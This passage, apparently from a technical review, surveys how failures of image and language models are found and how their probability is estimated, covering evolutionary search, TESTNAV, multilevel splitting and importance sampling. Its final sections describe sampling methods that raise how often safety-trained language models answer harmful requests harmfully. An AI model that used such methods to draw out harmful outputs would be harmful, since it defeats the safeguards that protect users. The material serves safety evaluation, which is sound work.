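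Volpi and Murino didn't retrain the face detector, so there is no similar check on its failures. They observed that it tended to fail when facial features such as the nose had deteriorated or were no longer visible, and the photographs were only 64 pixels wide to begin with. Evolutionary search had its largest lead in this experiment, and some of that lead may come from hiding the faces more thoroughly. Showing the transformed photographs to a few people would have established whether the faces were still recognizable.

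### What people see in generated failures

Several studies of other test generators did ask people about the generated inputs. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A digitally altered image of a dog can look very unrealistic and still be valid, because people can tell that it shows an animal. A valid image may also no longer match its original label, as with the upside-down 6.

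Riccio and Tonella collected misclassified images from five generators and had two of 220 participants label each one. On average, participants judged 96% of the handwritten digits valid. For photographs of house numbers, the figure was about 15 points lower, and only 38% of the valid images still showed the original digit. One generator, Sinvad, produced valid house numbers 90% of the time, but only 9% of those kept their original label, so most of its "failures" were clear pictures of a different digit.

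Software could not reliably replace the human judges. Riccio and Tonella tested two automatic validators, which reject images that look unlike the training data, and found that they agreed with people 78% of the time. People judged 46 house-number images from another generator, DeepJanus, to be valid, but both validators rejected all of them. Those images were black and white, while the training photographs were in colour. The validators also accepted four Sinvad images that people said showed no real object.

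Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, studied failures found by a genetic algorithm that altered the internal codes an image generator turns into pictures. The algorithm's fitness score was the classifier's confidence in the correct label minus its confidence in the highest-scoring wrong label, and the search stopped at the first misclassification. Two people then assessed each failure. The table shows the results for one type of generator, a diffusion model, with small and large initial mutation steps.

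| Task | Mutation step | Failures found | Judged valid | Valid, with original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small | 44 | 20 | 6 |
| Handwritten digits | Large | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | Small | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| House numbers | Large | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Small | 78 | 47 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Large | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | Small | 86 | 79 | 39 |
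| Teddy bears | Large | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | Small | 71 | 70 | 65 |
| Pizzas | Large | 73 | 73 | 63 |

On house numbers, larger steps raised the number of failures from 66 to 95 but cut the number of usable ones from 15 to 4, so a tester who counted only misclassifications would have chosen the worse setting. Across all three types of generator and both step sizes, 634 of 1,819 failures (35%) were valid and kept their label. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Maryam and colleagues didn't count an image as valid if the two assessors disagreed.

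Keeping the search close to typical images helps keep the failures realistic. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors accepted 11 of 25 failures (44%) on handwritten digits when the generator was unrestricted, and 80% when it was moderately restricted towards typical images. The samples were small, but the improvement is large.

A search that edits text can easily change its meaning or turn it into nonsense. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a search that replaces and deletes words until a classifier changes its answer. In a human evaluation, only 7% of the altered texts kept their original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The replacement words came from a language model that picks words to fit the sentence, and an antonym often fits well.

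None of these studies compares evolution with random search, so none shows that evolution spoils more inputs. They also alter one input at a time, whereas tuples are easier to check because a single human check covers a whole tuple. If people correctly label all 60 randomly chosen images after a transformation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of unreadable images. A tester could do this for the ten best tuples from each search. But checking afterwards would not help if a search had spent its whole budget on erased images, so the search itself needs some guidance towards faithful ones.

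### Searching for damage and fidelity together

Arif and colleagues guide the search by adding fidelity as a second objective. Their method, TESTNAV, uses the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II to look for the Pareto front between damage and fidelity. Damage is the drop in the model's score from its clean level, or zero if the score rises.

Each of the four benchmarks has its own four kinds of perturbation, with six levels each:

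- **Tiny-ImageNet**, 10,000 images. The perturbations are speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, and the classifier is 86.7% accurate on clean images.
- **QQP**, 1,000 pairs of questions that a model judges to be paraphrases or not. The perturbations are synonyms, typos, contractions and punctuation, and clean accuracy is 91.2%.
- **HumanEval and MBPP**, 164 and 974 programming tasks. The perturbations are typing errors, changes of letter case, and extra spaces and lines. The same model writes the code for both and passes 23.2% and 31.9% of the clean tasks.

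Each benchmark has two alternative measures of fidelity. For images, SSIM compares the structure of each altered picture with its original, while KID compares the whole altered set with the clean set. For text and code, chrF counts the character sequences that the original and altered texts share, and BERT-F1 compares a language model's representations of the two.

Arif and colleagues evaluated all 1,296 configurations on every benchmark, so they knew the true front before comparing the searches. They ran each search with ten random seeds, plotted the share of the front it had found against the number of different configurations it had tested, and used the area under that curve as its score. A search that tests configurations in random order scores about 0.5, because on average it has found half the front when it has tested half the space.

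Two of the comparison methods, a genetic algorithm and greedy search, score each configuration by the smaller of its damage and fidelity values, so it scores well only if both are high. The genetic algorithm evolves a population of configurations using this score. Greedy search moves one level at a time to the best neighbour and restarts when it gets stuck.

| Benchmark and fidelity measure | Configurations on the front | TESTNAV | Genetic algorithm | Greedy search | Random order |
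|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, SSIM | 27 | **0.704** | 0.540 | 0.557 | 0.510 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, KID | 27 | **0.686** | 0.552 | 0.464 | 0.503 |
| QQP, chrF | 13 | 0.646 | **0.693** | 0.638 | 0.526 |
| QQP, BERT-F1 | 12 | 0.651 | 0.707 | **0.782** | 0.514 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 20 | 0.729 | **0.753** | 0.742 | 0.502 |
| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 17 | 0.730 | 0.767 | **0.783** | 0.522 |
| MBPP, chrF | 24 | **0.697** | 0.640 | 0.681 | 0.514 |
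| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 30 | 0.690 | 0.631 | **0.751** | 0.490 |

TESTNAV beats random order everywhere and clearly leads on images. On text and code, it leads in only one of six settings, while greedy search, which is much simpler, leads in three. Arif and colleagues explain this by arguing that TESTNAV does best when the front is broad. The number of configurations on the front only partly supports this, because greedy search won on the largest front.

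TESTNAV needed to test between 36% and 89% of the space to recover an entire front. Testing in random order would require 92% to 97% on average, because the last member of the front tends to turn up near the end.

The most informative experiment removes one objective at a time. When the same evolutionary search maximised damage alone, it scored between 0.185 and 0.384, well below random order. The lowest score came on HumanEval with BERT-F1, where TESTNAV scored 0.730. Many configurations on the front are mild changes that do a little damage and leave the input almost intact. A search for damage alone finds the most heavily degraded inputs first and reaches the mild ones late, if at all.

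This is good evidence that searching for damage alone is a poor way to find the trade-off between damage and fidelity. It's weaker evidence about severe failures on faithful inputs, which testers most want to find, because mild and severe changes count equally toward the score. Searching for fidelity alone scored between 0.612 and 0.771. Its best score is higher than any of TESTNAV's, so in at least one setting a search that ignored damage recovered the front faster than TESTNAV did. A score that counted only configurations above some level of damage would be more useful.

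The tuning also favours TESTNAV. Arif and colleagues chose its population size and two other settings from 64 combinations, using 5,120 runs on the same four benchmarks as the comparison. The genetic algorithm used the same settings, which might not suit it. This makes TESTNAV's lead on images less certain and its losses on text and code more convincing.

A tester with a new model couldn't tune the search this way, because that requires knowing the true front, which is what the search is meant to find. Testers could often test all 1,296 configurations anyway. Volpi and Murino's spaces are thousands to hundreds of millions of times larger. TESTNAV's initial population of 110 is 8% of the 1,296 configurations, but it would cover almost none of those larger spaces.

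Fidelity measures can also differ from what people would recognise. On the images, SSIM and KID each give a front of 27 configurations, but 21 of those under SSIM involve only one or two kinds of perturbation, compared with 11 under KID. The choice of measure therefore determines which failures count as realistic, and neither measure tests whether a person could still name the object.

A small edit can reverse a text's meaning, as when two added letters change "the drug is safe" to "the drug is unsafe". *AtomEval* (2026) examines attacks that reword false claims to fool a fact-checking model, and reports that a rewording can be fluent and close to the original but assert something different. When it removed the invalid rewordings, some apparent weaknesses shrank sharply. Adding a second objective to a search steers it away from obviously ruined inputs, but people still need to read the results.

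### Searching inside the training distribution

Madan and colleagues avoid fidelity measures by controlling how they make the images. They rendered about half a million pictures of 3D objects in 11 categories, drawing the camera and lighting settings uniformly from fixed ranges. They always know the right label because they chose the object. Their method, CMA-Search, starts from a correctly classified picture and uses CMA-ES to search nearby settings, still within the training ranges, for one that causes an error. It stops after 15 rounds if it hasn't found one.

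The search succeeded 71% of the time with the camera and 42% with the lighting on a ResNet18, a small and widely used image classifier. The average change was only 1.83% of the settings' range for the camera and 6.52% for the light. The success rates come from ten batches of 20 images, so sampling error alone is around 3 points.

Such small changes should leave an object about as recognisable as before, which makes these failures more convincing than a face with no visible nose. But they were not rare. The same ResNet18 was only 75% accurate on random images from the same distribution, so a tester drawing camera and light settings at random would need four draws on average to find an error. The search also shows that errors lie very close to correct answers, which random draws from the whole range don't show.

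The table sets the search's success beside each model's error rate on random images.

| Model | Errors on random images | Camera search succeeds | Light search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 18% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 20% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 24% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 25% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 36% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 37% | 85% | 51% |
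| ViT | 42% | 85% | 65% |

The camera search succeeds more often on models that already make more errors. Madan and colleagues remark that its impact is far worse for transformers, the last three models in the table. But those models also made the most mistakes on random images, so the search's success on them may reflect their low accuracy rather than a separate weakness to small changes.

The errors found in Madan and colleagues' test on artificial points really were rare. The models were over 99% accurate, and the search still found errors near almost every point. These errors are also valid by definition, because the two classes' ranges of values don't overlap.

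A point can lie inside the training distribution and still be extremely unlikely. In the artificial data, each coordinate of a point in the first class is uniform between −10 and 10. Suppose a model takes 20 coordinates and fails only when their average exceeds 8. These points are all within the permitted range, but the chance of drawing one at random is less than one in a trillion. The search could find one by raising all 20 coordinates, while a user would almost never encounter one. Staying inside the training distribution keeps the label valid but doesn't make a failure likely in use. Estimating that likelihood requires the weights that reweighting supplies.

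For ordinary photographs, even the first kind of protection is approximate. Madan and colleagues extended the search to ImageNet by using another model to generate new views of each photograph. They left blurry views out of the results, and they acknowledge that they can't be sure the remaining ones belong to the original distribution.

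## Can a guided search also estimate how probable a failure is?

Random search can estimate the probability of a failure, but it needs far too many evaluations when the failure is very rare. Evolutionary search finds rare failures sooner, but it oversamples them by an unknown amount, so its results can't be used to estimate their probability. Two statistical methods, multilevel splitting and importance sampling, also steer towards failures, but they track exactly how much the steering changes the odds, so they can still estimate the probability.

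### The cost of plain sampling

A relative error of 10% requires a sample with about 100 failures, by the earlier formula √((1 − p)/(np)). When p = 10⁻⁶, that means 10⁸ draws, or 10¹¹ model runs at 1,000 photographs per evaluation.

A much smaller sample gives almost no information. With 5,500 draws, the tester sees no failure 99.5% of the time and estimates the probability as zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 1/5,500, which is about 180 times too high. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result that as the expected number of failures in the sample shrinks towards zero, the chance that the estimate is badly wrong approaches 100%.

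For Volpi and Murino's face detector, the random draws gave only an upper limit of about 0.005% on the probability of the most severe failures that evolutionary search found. The true probability could be one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. Choose a series of accuracies a₁ > a₂ > … > a, each lower than the last. Then

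P(a) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ given a₁) × … × P(a given the level before it),

where "P(a₂ given a₁)" is the share of tuples reaching a₁ that also reach a₂, weighted by q. If each factor is about 0.1, a thousand samples are enough to estimate it. A run goes as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 tuples from q and score them.
2. Find the accuracy that the worst 100 reach. This is the first level, and its estimated probability is 0.1.
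3. Discard the other 900 tuples and refill the population with copies of the survivors.
4. Change the copies at random, using moves that keep them distributed as q is beyond the level.
5. Return to step 2 with the new population. Multiply the estimate by 0.1 for each new level, and stop when the level reaches a. For the last factor, use the actual share of samples at or below a.

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a random tuple lowers the face detector's accuracy to 20% or less. With invented accuracies, a run might look like this:

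| Level | Accuracy reached by the worst tenth | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 76% | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 66% | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 53% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 20% | 10⁻⁶ |

The first population takes 1,000 evaluations. Each of the other five keeps 100 tuples that already have scores and needs 900 new ones, so the run takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 evaluations.

Each factor has a relative error of √(0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or 9.5%. If the six errors are independent, the relative error of the product is √6 × 9.5%, or about 23%. Plain sampling would need 18.5 million draws to match that. To reduce the error to 10%, splitting needs 5,400 tuples per level, or about 30,000 evaluations in total, while plain sampling needs 10⁸.

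The 23% error is calculated as if every population were 1,000 independent draws, but in practice the copies resemble their parents and one another. If 1,000 copies give only as much information as 250 independent draws at each level after the first, the error rises to about 43%. The tester can make the copies less alike by moving each one several times, but every move takes another evaluation. With ten moves per copy, the run would take 46,000 evaluations instead of 5,500. The simplest way to measure the real error is to repeat the run several times and look at the spread of the estimates.

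### The rule for accepting moves

Like an evolutionary algorithm, splitting selects the most damaging members of a population and varies them at random. It can even use Volpi and Murino's mutation. Its rule for accepting a mutated tuple is what allows it to estimate the probability of failure.

Under uniform sampling, the search accepts a new tuple if its accuracy is at or below the current level, even if it is less damaging than its parent. Otherwise, the search keeps the parent.

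For example, suppose the current level is 50% accuracy and only two tuples reach it, A at 10% and B at 40%. They are equally likely under q, so the correct share with accuracy of 20% or lower is 0.5. Mutation turns A into B as often as it turns B into A, so an evenly split population stays evenly split. If the tester accepted only moves that lowered accuracy, the whole population would end up at A and the estimated share would be 1. The same error at each of six levels would make the final estimate 64 times too high.

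If q is not uniform, the rule has a second part. A mutated tuple that passes the level is accepted with probability

min(1, q(new)/q(old)),

provided mutation is as likely to make the change as to reverse it. Suppose B is three times as likely as A, so that the population should hold 250 copies of A and 750 of B. The rule accepts every move from A to B but only a third of the moves from B to A. Equal numbers then move each way, and the proportions hold. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which statisticians use to sample from distributions that they can't draw from directly. When it rejects a move, the old tuple stays in the population and counts again. Removing such duplicates, as an evolutionary algorithm might, would upset the balance.

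Like evolutionary search, splitting needs scores that get gradually worse as inputs get closer to failure. Where all inputs score the same, there is no worst tenth to select, and splitting does no better than plain sampling.

Arief and colleagues report that splitting gives provably unbiased estimates, but that the spread of those estimates depends on how well the moves explore the region beyond each level. They knew of no proof that splitting with Metropolis–Hastings moves is efficient.

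### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws tuples from a second distribution, r, which produces failures much more often than q does. Each failure then counts in proportion to the likelihood ratio q(T)/r(T), so a tuple that r makes a thousand times more common counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is

P(a) ≈ (1/n) × Σ q(T)/r(T), summed over the draws with f(M, T, D) ≤ a.

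This is the same reweighting that converts uniform draws into a failure rate for actual use. Here the tester chooses the sampling distribution to make failures common.

The invented classifier from earlier fails only when all five places hold a harmful element. Under q, each place holds one with probability 10%, so P(a) = 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵. A tester who knows which elements are harmful could choose an r that puts one in each place half the time. A draw from r then fails with probability 0.5⁵, or one in 32. Each failure has the weight (0.1/0.5)⁵ = 0.00032, so the expected estimate is 0.00032 ÷ 32 = 10⁻⁵, which equals P(a).

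With 1,000 draws from r, the tester sees about 31 failures and gets a relative error of about 18%. Plain sampling would need 3.2 million draws for the same precision.

The ideal r would produce only failures, in the same proportions as q does. Every draw would then have the same weight, P(a), and a single draw would give the exact answer. But the tester can't calculate that weight without already knowing P(a), so in practice they have to learn roughly where the failures are and choose an r that covers them.

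### A missed region gives a confident underestimate

Arief and colleagues prove that if r covers some of the failures and misses others, the estimated failure probability can be seriously low and still look precise. Their example has one input, X, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and two failure regions, one on each side of the mean.

For example, let X be a change in a picture's brightness, measured in standard deviations. The model fails if the picture is at least 5 standard deviations too bright or at least 4.5 too dark. The bright failures have a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the dark ones 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the total is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who knows only about the bright failures draws 10,000 samples from a normal distribution centred on 5.

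| | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| True value | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Typical estimate | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Apparent relative error of the estimate | 2.4% |

The estimate is 13 times too low, yet its apparent error is tiny. About half the samples are failures, all with moderate weights, so the results show no sign of a problem. Taking more samples would only make the wrong figure look more precise. A check with 10,000 plain draws would have less than a 4% chance of finding even one failure.

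The method is still unbiased in the technical sense, meaning that the average over infinitely many repetitions is correct. A draw from r lands among the dark failures only about once in 10²¹ attempts, but its weight would then be at least 10¹⁵, and the tester would estimate a "probability" of more than 100 billion. These overestimates are too rare for any tester to see, but in the average they balance the underestimates that testers actually get.

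As a precaution, the tester can take a tenth of the draws from q itself. No weight can then exceed 10, which prevents the absurd estimates. But the tester would still have only 1,000 plain draws to find the dark failures, and would almost certainly miss them. The remedy is to include every failure region in r, for example by centring half the draws on each side, but the tester has to find all the regions first.

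Splitting can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model's accuracy falls gradually as pictures get brighter, but stays steady as they get darker until it suddenly collapses. The first level then discards nearly all the dark pictures, and small moves can't get back to them through the pictures of medium brightness, which cause no failures. The final estimate covers only the bright failures unless a few of the initial samples were dark failures.

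### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Researchers have recently applied both methods to language models and measured two kinds of rarity. A failure can be rare over inputs, meaning that few prompts cause it, or rare over outputs, meaning that the same prompt causes it only occasionally. The second kind occurs because a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt may produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts.

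Two models can have the same overall failure rate but fail in different ways. Suppose one model always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, while another has a 0.1% chance of failing on any prompt. Both fail on 0.1% of uses. Running one prompt 1,000 times would give the same outcome every time on the first model, but would have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure on the second.

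A classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture, so the tuples in Volpi and Murino's experiments are rare only among inputs. Wu and Hilton study the same kind of rarity in language models. In their experiments, the model always picks its most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so all the randomness comes from the prompt.

### Estimating rare inputs

Wu and Hilton built eight distributions of random prompts, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code, with each token drawn independently. They asked how often a prompt from each distribution would make a model output a particular target token next. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They ran each model on 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution to get close approximations of the true probabilities for comparison.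 They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most targets even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. ITGIS (Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling) samples a token more often if it tends to raise the model's score for the target, and treats each position in the prompt separately. MHIS (Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling) changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

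The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal values without searching for a prompt that triggers the failure. GLD (Gaussian Logit Difference) fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. QLD (Quadratic Logit Decomposition) splits the internal values for each prompt into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts. This turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but assumes the two parts are independent.

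If the true probability is p and the estimate is p̂, the loss is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is 0 for an exact estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average losses over the eight distributions. The first row is the best single guess for all the targets, which stands in for plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
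| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. MHIS performed best on the largest model, perhaps because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. But Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling fails whenever finding an example is too hard. They imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. A search would never succeed, yet the probability of any given output is easy to work out by treating the outputs as random.

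The losses in the table also make the methods look better than they are. The loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a tester with a new model wouldn't have those true probabilities. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates.

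They also introduce a splitting method called GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting). Splitting is awkward to apply to text because changing one token can completely change the model's response. GA-AMLS therefore works on the model's final activations, the internal numbers that the model converts into a score for each token. It fits a distribution to the activations from about 65,000 real prompts. It then raises the level in steps, each time keeping the 40% of samples in which the target comes closest to having the top score. The moves between levels drift towards common activations, and the acceptance rule rejects any that fall below the current level.

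On the same models and prompt distributions, the best method depended on the loss function. When it penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, QLD did best because it tends to overestimate. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets, and the earlier adjustment had hidden these zeros.

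The losses behind these averages vary widely between prompt distributions. With the roughly equal penalties, GA-AMLS had a loss of 6 on the one-layer model for Python code ending in a colon, compared with 58 for QLD. For hexadecimal strings on the two-layer model, GA-AMLS had a loss of 273, compared with 66 for QLD. Parulekar and Liu attribute the largest underestimates to a poor fit between the assumed distribution of activations and the real one. The acceptance rule can't correct for this, because it preserves whatever distribution the tester gives it.

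GA-AMLS also takes a lot of computation. With 2,000 samples and 900 moves per level, a target with a probability of 10⁻⁶ needs about 15 levels, or 27 million checks. Each check takes little computation because it runs only the last step of the model, but it requires access to the model's internal values, so a tester with only black-box access could not use the method. The activations it finds may also not correspond to any possible prompt.

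Even the reference values are imprecise for the rarest targets. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion prompts produce only about four hits, so the reference value has a relative error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu's results also come from models with at most four layers and cover only single-token failures, so they don't show how the methods would rank on a modern assistant.

### Estimating rare outputs

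*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measures how often a fixed prompt produces a harmful answer. It sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

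The paper uses importance sampling to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. It draws answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful ones more often, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. The paper reports that this method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers and can estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. The comparison is rough at that level, because 10,000 answers from plain sampling contain only one harmful answer on average.

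The probability also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Even harmless rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt is little help in estimating the rate across all the ways people might ask.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that doesn't need an altered model. The method pauses the model partway through writing many answers to the same prompt, sorts the unfinished answers into bins by how promising they look, and gives each bin about the same number of continuations. Every unfinished answer has a weight, and the total weight of each bin never changes.

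Suppose 1,000 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look as if they might turn harmful. The method replaces those ten, whose total weight is 0.01, with 500 copies weighing 0.00002 each. It reduces the other 990 to 500 weighing 0.00198 each. If 50 of the copies turn out harmful and none of the other answers do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

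Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the answers are sorted. The method needs no acceptance rule, because the original model writes every continuation. It also keeps some unpromising answers at every stage, which reduces the risk of losing an unexpected kind of failure. A tester could apply the method to tuples by drawing them one element at a time and redistributing the unfinished tuples.

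In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic continuation of a particular opening with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, estimated from a million plain samples. Liu and colleagues ran each method up to 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. The last column gives the number of plain samples needed to match the precision of one guided sample. The figures for the two Weighted Ensemble versions are published, and the others are calculated from the published spreads.

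| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Plain samples per guided sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC (a learned sampling method) | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |
| Importance sampling from an altered model | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |
| Weighted Ensemble, sorted by toxicity so far | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| Weighted Ensemble, best version | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |

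The best version sorts answers by the model's internal values at first and by toxicity later. Its average over 40 runs is within 5% of the reference, but a single run is typically off by more than the probability itself. With that much spread, the average should be off by about 25%, so the close match is partly luck. The other three methods were less precise than plain sampling with the same number of samples, so misdirected guidance can be worse than none.

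Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of harmful request on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. The best sorting rule outperformed both rival methods on all three. Two of the failures were not very rare, with probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, and plain sampling with as many samples should have been about as precise. For the third, with a probability of 0.25%, the spread between runs was less than half what plain sampling would give.

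Importance sampling missed some of the failures in a further experiment. Liu and colleagues set up each method to estimate the probability of very toxic stories, then reused the same samples to estimate the probability under a broader definition of toxicity. That second probability was actually 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Importance sampling from an altered model estimated 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, less than half of that, because its samples were concentrated on the original kind of failure. The best version of Weighted Ensemble in this test came within about 1% of the true value.

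### Search first, then estimate

A tester can use evolutionary search to find where the failures are and one of these methods to estimate their probability. Wu and Hilton note that any method of searching for failures can become an importance sampler, as long as the tester can calculate the likelihood ratios. For tuples, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the evolutionary search several times and collect the failing tuples from different parts of the space.
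2. Build a distribution r that draws tuples similar to these, with some draws from q mixed in.
3. Fix r, then draw and score new tuples from it.
4. Weight each new failure by q(T)/r(T) and average over all the new draws.

The new draws are essential because nobody can calculate the ratio for tuples the evolutionary run has already tested. The chance that the run produces a given tuple depends on everything earlier in the run. When r is fixed, the ratio is simple to calculate.

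When each of the five harmful elements in the example lowered accuracy a little, the guided search found a failing tuple in about 114 evaluations. The tester can then change one place in the tuple at a time, trying all 189 other pairs of operation and strength there, to learn which keep the failure, which takes 5 × 189 = 945 evaluations. With another 1,000 draws from the shifted distribution, the tester can estimate the probability of failure to within about 18%. The total is about 2,060 evaluations, compared with 3.2 million for plain sampling.

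CMA-ES makes it easier to choose r because it draws from a normal distribution with a known formula. The tester can fix this distribution after a search and use it as r. By then it may cover only a small part of one failure region, so the tester should widen it and add the regions found in other runs.

To account for regions that the search only partly explored, Arief and colleagues train a classifier on the search's results to predict which settings fail, then enlarge the predicted failure region until it should contain every failure. Estimating the probability of this larger region gives an upper limit on the failure probability instead of a best guess. The guarantee assumes that if one setting fails, every more extreme setting fails too. Tuples can break that assumption because their elements can cancel each other out.

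Without such a guarantee, the tester can still use plain random draws to bound the probability of failures the search missed. If 3,000 draws produce no failure outside the known regions, the rule of three puts the total probability of the missed failures at no more than 0.1%. In the example, the tester could report that the known failures have a probability of about 10⁻⁵, and that unknown ones could be up to 100 times as common.
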